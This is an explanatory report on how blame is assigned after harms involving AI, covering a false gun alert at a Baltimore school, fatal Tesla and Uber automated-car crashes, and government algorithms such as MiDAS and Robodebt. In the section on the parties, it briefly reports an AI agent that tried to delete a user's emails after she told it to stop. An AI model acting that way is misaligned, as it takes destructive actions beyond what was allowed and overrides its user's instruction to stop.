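# What public AI incident records show about how blame is assigned after harm

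## Who can be blamed for an AI harm, and where the public record comes from

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm, or nearly did. The examples on the AI Incident Database's *About* page include a driverless car that kills a pedestrian, trading software that triggers a market crash and a face-recognition system that leads to an innocent person's arrest. Since the 2010s, journalists, courts, regulators and a few volunteer-run databases have built a public record of such events. Much of it concerns who made the system, who chose to use it, who should have stepped in and who ought to pay. Usually several people and organisations contributed to the event, so each can blame another.

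### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had been eating Doritos after football practice. Gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, had flagged an object in his hand on a school camera. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 1250*.

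According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert's alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, the officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

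Each party then defended its own part and attributed the decisive step to someone else. BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun* reports that Omnilert regretted the incident, said its involvement ended once the alert was marked as resolved, and maintained that the system had "operated as designed". The police said their officers had acted "appropriately and proportionally" on the information they had, and that the principal had missed the reviewers' verdict. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* describes the principal's letter to parents, in which she said that she had reported the matter to the resource officer and that he had called the police. The school district said that principals receive these alerts only "for awareness purposes" and promised reminders about procedure.

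Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings that November. The office found no bias in the software, which analyzes objects and does not consider race or gender. It concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had prompted the alert, while Omnilert had cited the lighting on the bag. It also found that anyone who opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in could miss the text message cancelling it. The district told investigators that it had trained its administrators in person, but it produced no attendance logs, so the office could not confirm this. The district still said that the report affirmed its account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believed that race had played a part and asked whether the principal would have called anyone had the boys been white, a question that the finding about the software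 does not address.

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends sued. *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. The students allege that Omnilert's human reviewers missed the error before forwarding the alert, and that officers handcuffed all four students. They also allege that school officials "unleashed this technology on their own students", a phrase from the complaint quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

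### The parties

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the developer as whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology, and the deployer as whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in the real-world setting. At Kenwood, the developer is Omnilert and the deployer is the school district. The two roles overlap, however, because Omnilert's staff check alerts before a school sees them, so the company also did some of the operating.

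The user is the person who operates the system or talks to it. In this case, the users are the safety officials and the principal who received the alert. Atherton and McGregor put users in the deployer category along with attackers who use an AI system against other people, so a school board and a fraudster can appear in the same column of the database. Keeping users separate helps when studying blame, because developers and deployers so often blame them.

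Some victims, such as Allen, never used the system. In other cases the victim is also the user. The AI Incident Database lists Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, as both deployer and harmed party in an incident where an AI agent reportedly tried to delete her emails after she told it to stop.

A supervising human is someone whose job includes catching the system's mistakes before they hurt anybody, such as Omnilert's reviewers or the district officials who cancelled the alert. These people come last in the chain and are the easiest to see. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

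Nobody can sue the AI system itself. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they cannot owe a duty or be liable for breaking one. The paper also excludes them from moral responsibility because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the ground that the systems lack consciousness or understanding. So an inquiry that finds a wrong output has to continue until it identifies a person or an institution. Porter and colleagues warn that it may stop too soon, at the nearest human operator, who is often the easiest party to sue but often not the one most at fault.

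### Causing a harm, being blamed for it and paying for it

Porter and colleagues identify causes with a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice to produce the result. The principal would have had nothing to report without the alert, and the cancellation would have held if she had not called. The alert and the call are therefore both causes, and the test does not rank them. Atherton and McGregor similarly ask editors whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They warn that a system "implicated" in an incident need not be solely responsible for it.

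According to Porter and colleagues, a person who causes a harm deserves blame only if they could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The principal did cause the police response. Whether she deserves blame for it depends on whether she should have seen the cancellation, and the inspector general's finding about phone screens counts partly in her favour. People so easily confuse causing a harm with being to blame for it that NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advises those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether. Porter and colleagues think this caution can go too far, because causing a harm is only one of the conditions for blame.

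Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, see some use even in blaming the machine. An institution can learn from a complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" that its staff have lost authority. The suggestion is sensible, but the article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that organisations that read complaints this way find their faults sooner.

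A few legal rules determine who pays in most cases. In negligence, the most common basis for a claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Under strict product liability, the claimant need not show carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Whether software counts as a product is disputed. Killoran and Park match developers with product liability, deployers with negligence, and users with the rules on a claimant's own carelessness. Real suits don't always follow this division. The Kenwood students, for example, accuse Omnilert, the developer, of negligence in the service it provided.

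Comparative fault divides losses among the parties according to their share of the fault. Suppose an injured user suffers $100,000 in losses, and a jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the deployer, 30 percent on the developer and 20 percent on the user. If each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer owes $50,000, the developer owes $30,000, and the user bears the remaining $20,000. Many US states also deny recovery to a claimant who carries half or more of the fault. Maryland is one of the few that keep contributory negligence, an older and harsher rule under which almost any carelessness by the claimant defeats a negligence claim entirely instead of just reducing the damages.

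A party can also pay for a harm without being found at fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Most civil suits never reach a verdict. In a settlement, the claimant drops the claim in return for money, the defendant usually admits nothing, and both sides often keep the terms secret. The court makes no finding of fault. A settlement suggests that the defendant preferred paying to facing the cost, risk and publicity of a trial, which is weak evidence about what happened.

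### Seven deflections

An attribution is a public statement or official finding that a named party is responsible for a harm. A deflection is the accused party's argument that the responsibility lies elsewhere, or nowhere. Seven of them recur:

1. The user misused it. Amazon put two outages in its cloud service down to user error after a press report, cited by Killoran and Park, had blamed an AI coding bot.
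2. A human was supposed to check it. Omnilert said of Kenwood that its software exists to raise possible threats for people to verify.
3. A supplier or customer did it. When a 2025 summer reading list turned out to contain invented books, the Philadelphia Inquirer blamed the company that had supplied it, King Features, as recounted in Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*.
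4. The AI acted on its own. Killoran and Park imagine a hospital that answers for a harmful recommendation by saying "the algorithm made the decision".
5. People were warned. Omnilert's website concedes that "real-world gun detection is messy", which is the sort of sentence a company can later cite.
6. Someone else committed a crime. The seller of a gun detector that missed a pistol can point to the person who fired it.
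7. The system did not cause the harm. UnitedHealth, an American insurer accused of letting an algorithm cut off elderly patients' care, replied that the tool served only as a guide and made no coverage decisions.

Companies freely combine these defenses. UnitedHealth also relied on the human check, saying that human reviewers had made every decision. But a deployer that stresses its human reviewers will struggle to argue that the machine acted alone. Plaintiffs can also dispute whether a company's warning was adequate. A student injured in a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville is suing Omnilert, whose software allegedly failed to spot the gun, and claims that the company disclosed too little about how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the software.

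A deflection can also be true. King Features did supply the reading list, and according to Fortune (2025) it then fired the writer who had used AI to produce the list, so blame passed from the newspaper to its supplier to a freelancer. Calling a deflection successful therefore means only that the accused party avoided the consequence at stake in that setting. The outcome is what followed for the parties, whether payment, punishment, a change to the product, a new law, or nothing.

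### Where blame is decided, and what each record leaves out

Blame in the press can damage reputations and sometimes lead to job losses, and there is no fixed standard of proof. Reporters cover an incident first and often stop before the investigators finish. The AI Incident Database's entry on Kenwood is based on three news reports from 2025 and does not include the inspector general's report or the lawsuit. Its summary does not mention the cancellation, and a machine-made label gives "AI" as the main cause. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, states that the false alert "directly led" to the handcuffing. Both descriptions omit the eleven minutes between the cancellation and the principal's call, and so leave out most of the case against the school.

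AI incident databases are limited by their sources. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain that the founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed findings after an accident. AI has no equivalent investigators across the many industries that use it. The database therefore depends mainly on news coverage, which seldom includes technical detail and also determines which incidents are recorded. Its editors, Atherton and McGregor, describe it as a record of publicly documented allegations, which they do not judge.

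A court decides a much narrower question, which is whether this claimant has proved this claim against this defendant. The usual standard is "more likely than not" in a civil case and "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal one, so a company can escape prosecution and still lose a suit over the same event. Court files hold documents that reporters rarely get, but they open with one side's allegations. The Kenwood students, citing the inspector general, allege that more than 99 percent of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) shows that the inspector general had measured how many alerts required a call to the police. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that then reached the district required such a call. Some of the others involved replica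 weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Someone who read only the complaint would mistake the share of alerts that needed no police for the software's error rate.

Regulators and other official investigators can demand records and inspect procedures, within the limits of their mandate. Maryland's inspector general issued recommendations and gave the district a deadline for a written reply. Compensation for the students is up to the court. Some regulators can act before anyone has been hurt. For example, a 2024 ban on unsupported marketing claims by Evolv, another seller of weapon scanners, addressed what the company had told its customers.

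The same party can therefore do well in one forum and badly in another. Omnilert has an official finding that its software showed no bias, but the students don't need to prove bias to win a negligence claim. The officers may persuade a judge that they acted reasonably on what the precinct had told them, and the public may still think the episode disgraceful. Public bodies also often have an advantage in court, because immunities and caps on damages can protect them where a private company would have to pay in full.

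The accused party chooses what its own statement covers. An official response, as Richards and colleagues use the term, is a direct public acknowledgement of an incident by the developer or deployer. A fuller response also explains what happened, why, and what will prevent a repeat. Companies often leave out the last part. According to the AI Incident Database, Facebook clearly explained how a network called The BL had used its services to manipulate people and how the company removed the accounts, but gave no details on preventing a recurrence. Lawyers have a reason to limit the detail in such statements, because a claimant can use a company's public admission against it in court. In its statement on Kenwood, Omnilert expressed regret that the incident had occurred and concern for the student, then said that the process had "functioned as intended".

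## Crashes of automated cars, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2019, three fatal crashes in the United States raised the question of whether the company behind the software or the person supervising the car is responsible when a car partly drives itself. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the first two in depth. The NTSB names a "probable cause" for each accident but does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Many readers will still take the probable cause as a finding of fault.

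### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, with Autopilot on, when a truck turned left across his lanes. Autopilot was a set of driver aids, including one that kept the car at a chosen speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and another that steered it within its lane. The car struck the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed Brown. Neither he nor the car had braked.

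Tesla told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel, but the weight of a hand was enough to clear them. Tesla's manual also said to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, but the software still allowed automatic steering there.

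Green Car Reports quotes Tesla's statement that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed" the white trailer against a bright sky. Two federal agencies drew different conclusions from much the same facts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that carmakers had built the emergency braking of that period to prevent rear-end collisions, and that none of the companies the agency surveyed had a system meant to brake for crossing traffic. Autopilot had worked as designed and required the driver's "continual and full attention". By NHTSA's reconstruction, Brown could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds.

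Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, objected that NHTSA had "blamed the human" and failed to hold Tesla responsible for its marketing. NHTSA had said the name "Autopilot" was outside the scope of its inquiry. It also said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

Eight months later, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver", Good Morning America reported. NHTSA had asked whether the car performed as Tesla intended and as well as its competitors, a test that an unsafe design can pass. The NTSB asked whether the intended design was safe, given that people are bad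 at watching a machine that rarely fails.

The truck driver received a traffic citation. Neither agency penalized Tesla, so the company had, for the time being, deflected blame by insisting that drivers had a duty to pay attention. Tesla had already changed the software in September 2016, while both inquiries were still open. Warnings now came sooner, and a driver who received three of them lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. Drivers could still turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

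### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

Uber was developing a driverless car. On 18 March 2018, one of its test vehicles, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around a mapped loop in Tempe with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing her bicycle across the road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. She died at the scene.

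The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 350 feet away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
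| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
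| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency detected, braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | (no change) | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

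Early coverage concentrated on the brakes. Connecticut Public's *NTSB* (2018) mentioned Uber's "disabled emergency brake system" in its headline. That phrase combines two separate decisions described in the final report. One was to switch off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's system, but a British research centre repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and found that the standard car either missed it or slowed down considerably.

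Uber had also restricted its software's braking to prevent violent stops at false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.71 g (the car could manage roughly 0.92 g on that road), the software did nothing for one second and gave the operator no alert. If avoiding the crash still required braking beyond that limit, the software then sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It never braked hard just to soften an impact. This design left the most dangerous situations to Vasquez, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

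Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The camera inside the car shows her looking toward the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her.

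The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react, which was enough to prevent the crash. Video from the car makes the road look very dark and shows Herzberg only two seconds before the collision, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found that a person could see far better than the camera. In a police test, an officer spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet.

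Uber had made a lapse like this more likely and harder to catch. Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the loop 73 times and received a performance reward. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan.

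The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's light oversight of testing, as contributing factors. It did not list the brick path on the median, which looked like a walkway even though signs forbade people to cross there. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

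The NTSB's own evidence makes the ranking debatable. In the same report, the board calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and if it is typical, a company that relies on one unmonitored person should expect it. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, came close to saying so in a separate statement, where he called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and attributed "complacency" to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez.

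### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of a neighbouring county who had taken over the case, wrote that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Her letter gave little explanation and came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's management. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

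In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) compare the causes of the crash with the legal results. They list Uber's limited risk analysis, deactivation of the automatic braking, limited monitoring of Vasquez and poor safety culture as causes, and describe liability for each as "not tested". They see the settlement as a missed chance to find out how civil law treats such failures. They also report that Uber preferred to call the case "resolved" because it had not admitted liability. No court considered whether Uber was negligent.

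Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, each car carried two people and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and had removed the one-second delay. Its own simulation suggested that the revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made all these changes well before the grand jury indicted Vasquez, so her prosecution could not have prompted them.

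### Gardena, California, December 2019

On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, at 74 mph. It ran a red light and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, worked for a limousine service. Like Brown, he was supposed to watch the road and step in when Autopilot reached its limits. Tesla's manual had long warned against using automatic steering on city streets. A Tesla engineer later testified that nobody had touched the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

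Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) describe him as apparently the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partially automated driving system. He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but the judge gave him probation with community service and 90 days of house arrest. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution (Fortune, 2023). *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (Claims Journal, 2023) reports that Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse was one of the two victims, thought both Riad and Tesla deserved harsher consequences.

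Tesla's share of the blame came later and in other forums. In December 2023 it recalled more than two million vehicles to strengthen the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention. NHTSA closed a second Autopilot investigation after the recall, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role. It judged that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. This was close to the NTSB's view of the Williston crash, which NHTSA had not shared in 2017. In September 2025 Tesla settled a civil suit over the Gardena deaths (Carrier Management, 2025). By then Tesla crashes were so common in the AI Incident Database that Richards and colleagues treated them as one of its typical incidents. NHTSA had required companies to report crashes of this kind since 2021.

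### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) draws on older accidents, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Ryan and colleagues use a related term, "liability sink", for an operator who takes the blame for AI outputs that they did not create and may not understand well enough. Either term fits only if the operator had little real control and took more of the blame than the facts justify.

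There is a serious argument that the three drivers had enough control to be at fault. Brown, Vasquez and Aziz Riad needed only to look through the windscreen, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 had minutes to make sense of confusing instruments. The drivers also had working brakes and an explicit duty to pay attention. Vasquez knew that Uber prohibited phones, and her account to investigators did not match the data. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds in which they could have saved Herzberg's life, so it is hard to call Vasquez a mere scapegoat.

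But people perform this duty badly. The NTSB cites decades of research from aviation, shipping and industrial control in which operators stopped noticing failures, more often when the automation was more reliable. The companies could have acted on this research, but the drivers could not redesign their own jobs. Vasquez had no say in removing the second operator or in the silent one-second delay. She still bears some of the blame because she controlled where she looked, but less of it because she had very little control over how much depended on her attention.

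Whether the second condition, excess blame, is met depends on the forum. In the criminal courts, Tempe fits Elish's description well, because Vasquez was the only person charged over a death that the NTSB linked to several of Uber's management decisions. Some of this imbalance arises because prosecutors can prove one person's recklessness from a video much more easily than they can build a criminal case from many employees' separate engineering and staffing choices. Outside the courtroom the description fits less well, since the press and investigators criticised Uber heavily. In Gardena, similarly, only Aziz Riad got a criminal record, while Tesla eventually faced a recall and a civil settlement. At Williston, the official findings spread the blame among Brown, the truck driver and Tesla's design, and nobody went on trial.

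### Do people blame the human or the machine?

Elish's cases were accidents that had already attracted attention, so they can't show whether people generally favour the machine when they assign blame. Experiments can test this. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver controlled the car, the secondary driver could override the primary, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, for example when the secondary driver wrongly overrode a safe course, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When one driver was human, the other was a machine, and both erred because the primary headed for the pedestrian and the secondary failed to intervene, participants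 blamed the machine less than the human.

The Tempe crash is close to that last case, since the software failed to brake and Vasquez failed to take over. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars, so the cars could be poorly regulated if juries set the safety standards. They suggested federal rules instead.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) seem to have found the opposite. In the two studies of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, participants judged mistakes made by an automated vehicle or a human driver in situations of varying difficulty. Difficulty affected how much blame they assigned, but they blamed the automated vehicle more than the human throughout, even in situations harder for a machine.

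The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Awad and colleagues had participants divide responsibility between a human and a machine in the same car. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone, so there was no inattentive supervisor to take some of the blame. If both findings carry over to real accidents, people would blame a company less for a faulty car with a human supervisor than for the same car without one, even if the supervisor does little to improve safety.

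That assumption is doubtful, because the participants read short fictional accounts without anything like Uber's staffing records or the log of Brown's hands on the wheel. Jurors can hear such evidence for weeks. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent to blame for another fatal Autopilot crash, although the company had argued that the distracted driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025).

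## Wrong decisions by government algorithms, 2013 to 2026

When a government agency uses software to look for fraud or identify a suspect, a false accusation is itself the harm. The first person blamed is therefore usually the victim, and the agency that accused them also decides, at least at first, whether to believe their denial.

MiDAS in Michigan and Robodebt in Australia were simple automation that applied fixed rules. Facial recognition and the Dutch tax authority's risk model used machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples.

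### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to decide whether people who had received unemployment benefits had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a related federal suit, claimants alleged that the program compared their reports with employers' records and spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked for one month and claimed benefits the next could therefore appear to have hidden income. The program sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the program also looked back six years, so some of the disputed claims dated from 2007.

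By August 2015 MiDAS had flagged more than 50,000 cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found a 93 percent error rate, but InsuranceNewsNet applies that figure only to findings that no human had reviewed. Michigan Public (2022) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, while a news report in the AI Incident Database gives that number as the total accused, rightly or wrongly. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state eventually admitted that it had imposed large fines automatically and that nobody had double-checked the program's conclusions.

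The state's review and a federal lawsuit reversed many of the accusations. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to notify people it suspected of fraud and give them time to respond. It refunded the money it had taken but refused to pay further damages. Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" while running for state attorney general in 2018, but she kept fighting the claimants after taking office. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against the state in 2022, and the state settled that October for $20 million.

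About 3,000 people share that sum, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). This averages less than $7,000 each before legal fees. The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, which left out more than nine in ten of the 40,000.

### Robodebt in Australia

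The Australian government ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a yearly total. The program divided that total by the number of fortnights, compared the average with the income the person had reported, and treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Under a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100 that fortnight. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.

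| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, first half | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, second half | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | $550 | $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight, second half | $550 | $550 |
| Debt for the 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

She reported everything accurately but now owes the government $5,850. To clear the debt, she must find old payslips showing when she earned the money.

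Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not work regular full-time hours and a student's academic year does not match the tax year. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had spotted the problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

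Tribunals struck down debts based on averaging in many individual cases, but the Robodebt scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. It ended only when the government faced a test case in the Federal Court, where it conceded in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. By then the government had claimed $1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). That judgment approved a class settlement under which the government paid $112 million in compensation on top of refunds.

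In July 2023 the royal commission's report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It uncovered evidence that allowed the claimants to reopen their settlement and argue that ministers and officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million, more than four times the original compensation. About 125,000 people will share it, and the scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). That is well above the $1.73 billion the government originally tried to recover.

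### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning and notes that the officials received no explanation for a high score. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds. Some parents had only sent a document late (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The authority ordered families to repay thousands of euros. About 11,000 parents faced extra checks because they had dual nationality.

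The model explains only part of this. It made some families more likely to be checked, but laws and official policy determined how harshly the authority treated the errors it found. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry whose title means "blind to people and justice", concluded that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. Agencies also had a financial incentive to look for more fraud, because they could count the recovered money as a return on that work. Under the same laws, a perfectly fair way of choosing whom to check would probably have changed which families the authority ruined over small mistakes, but it would still have ruined some.

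Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that stopping the benefits was illegal and that some parents deserved compensation. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials discussed the memo and then hid it until MPs' questions exposed it in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a role. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

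The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry later paid €30,000 or more in compensation to each of at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Those payments would total at least €600 million. The number of people compensated is therefore a poor guide to how many the authority harmed.

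### Robert Williams and facial recognition in Detroit

Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a set of measurements and searches a database for the most similar faces. It can return a close match even if the person in the photograph is not in the database.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police had used software sold by DataWorks Plus, which matched an image from the shop's security camera to his driving licence photo. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that year that the state police had warned Detroit, in bold capitals on the document they sent, that the match was "an investigative lead only" and not grounds for arrest.

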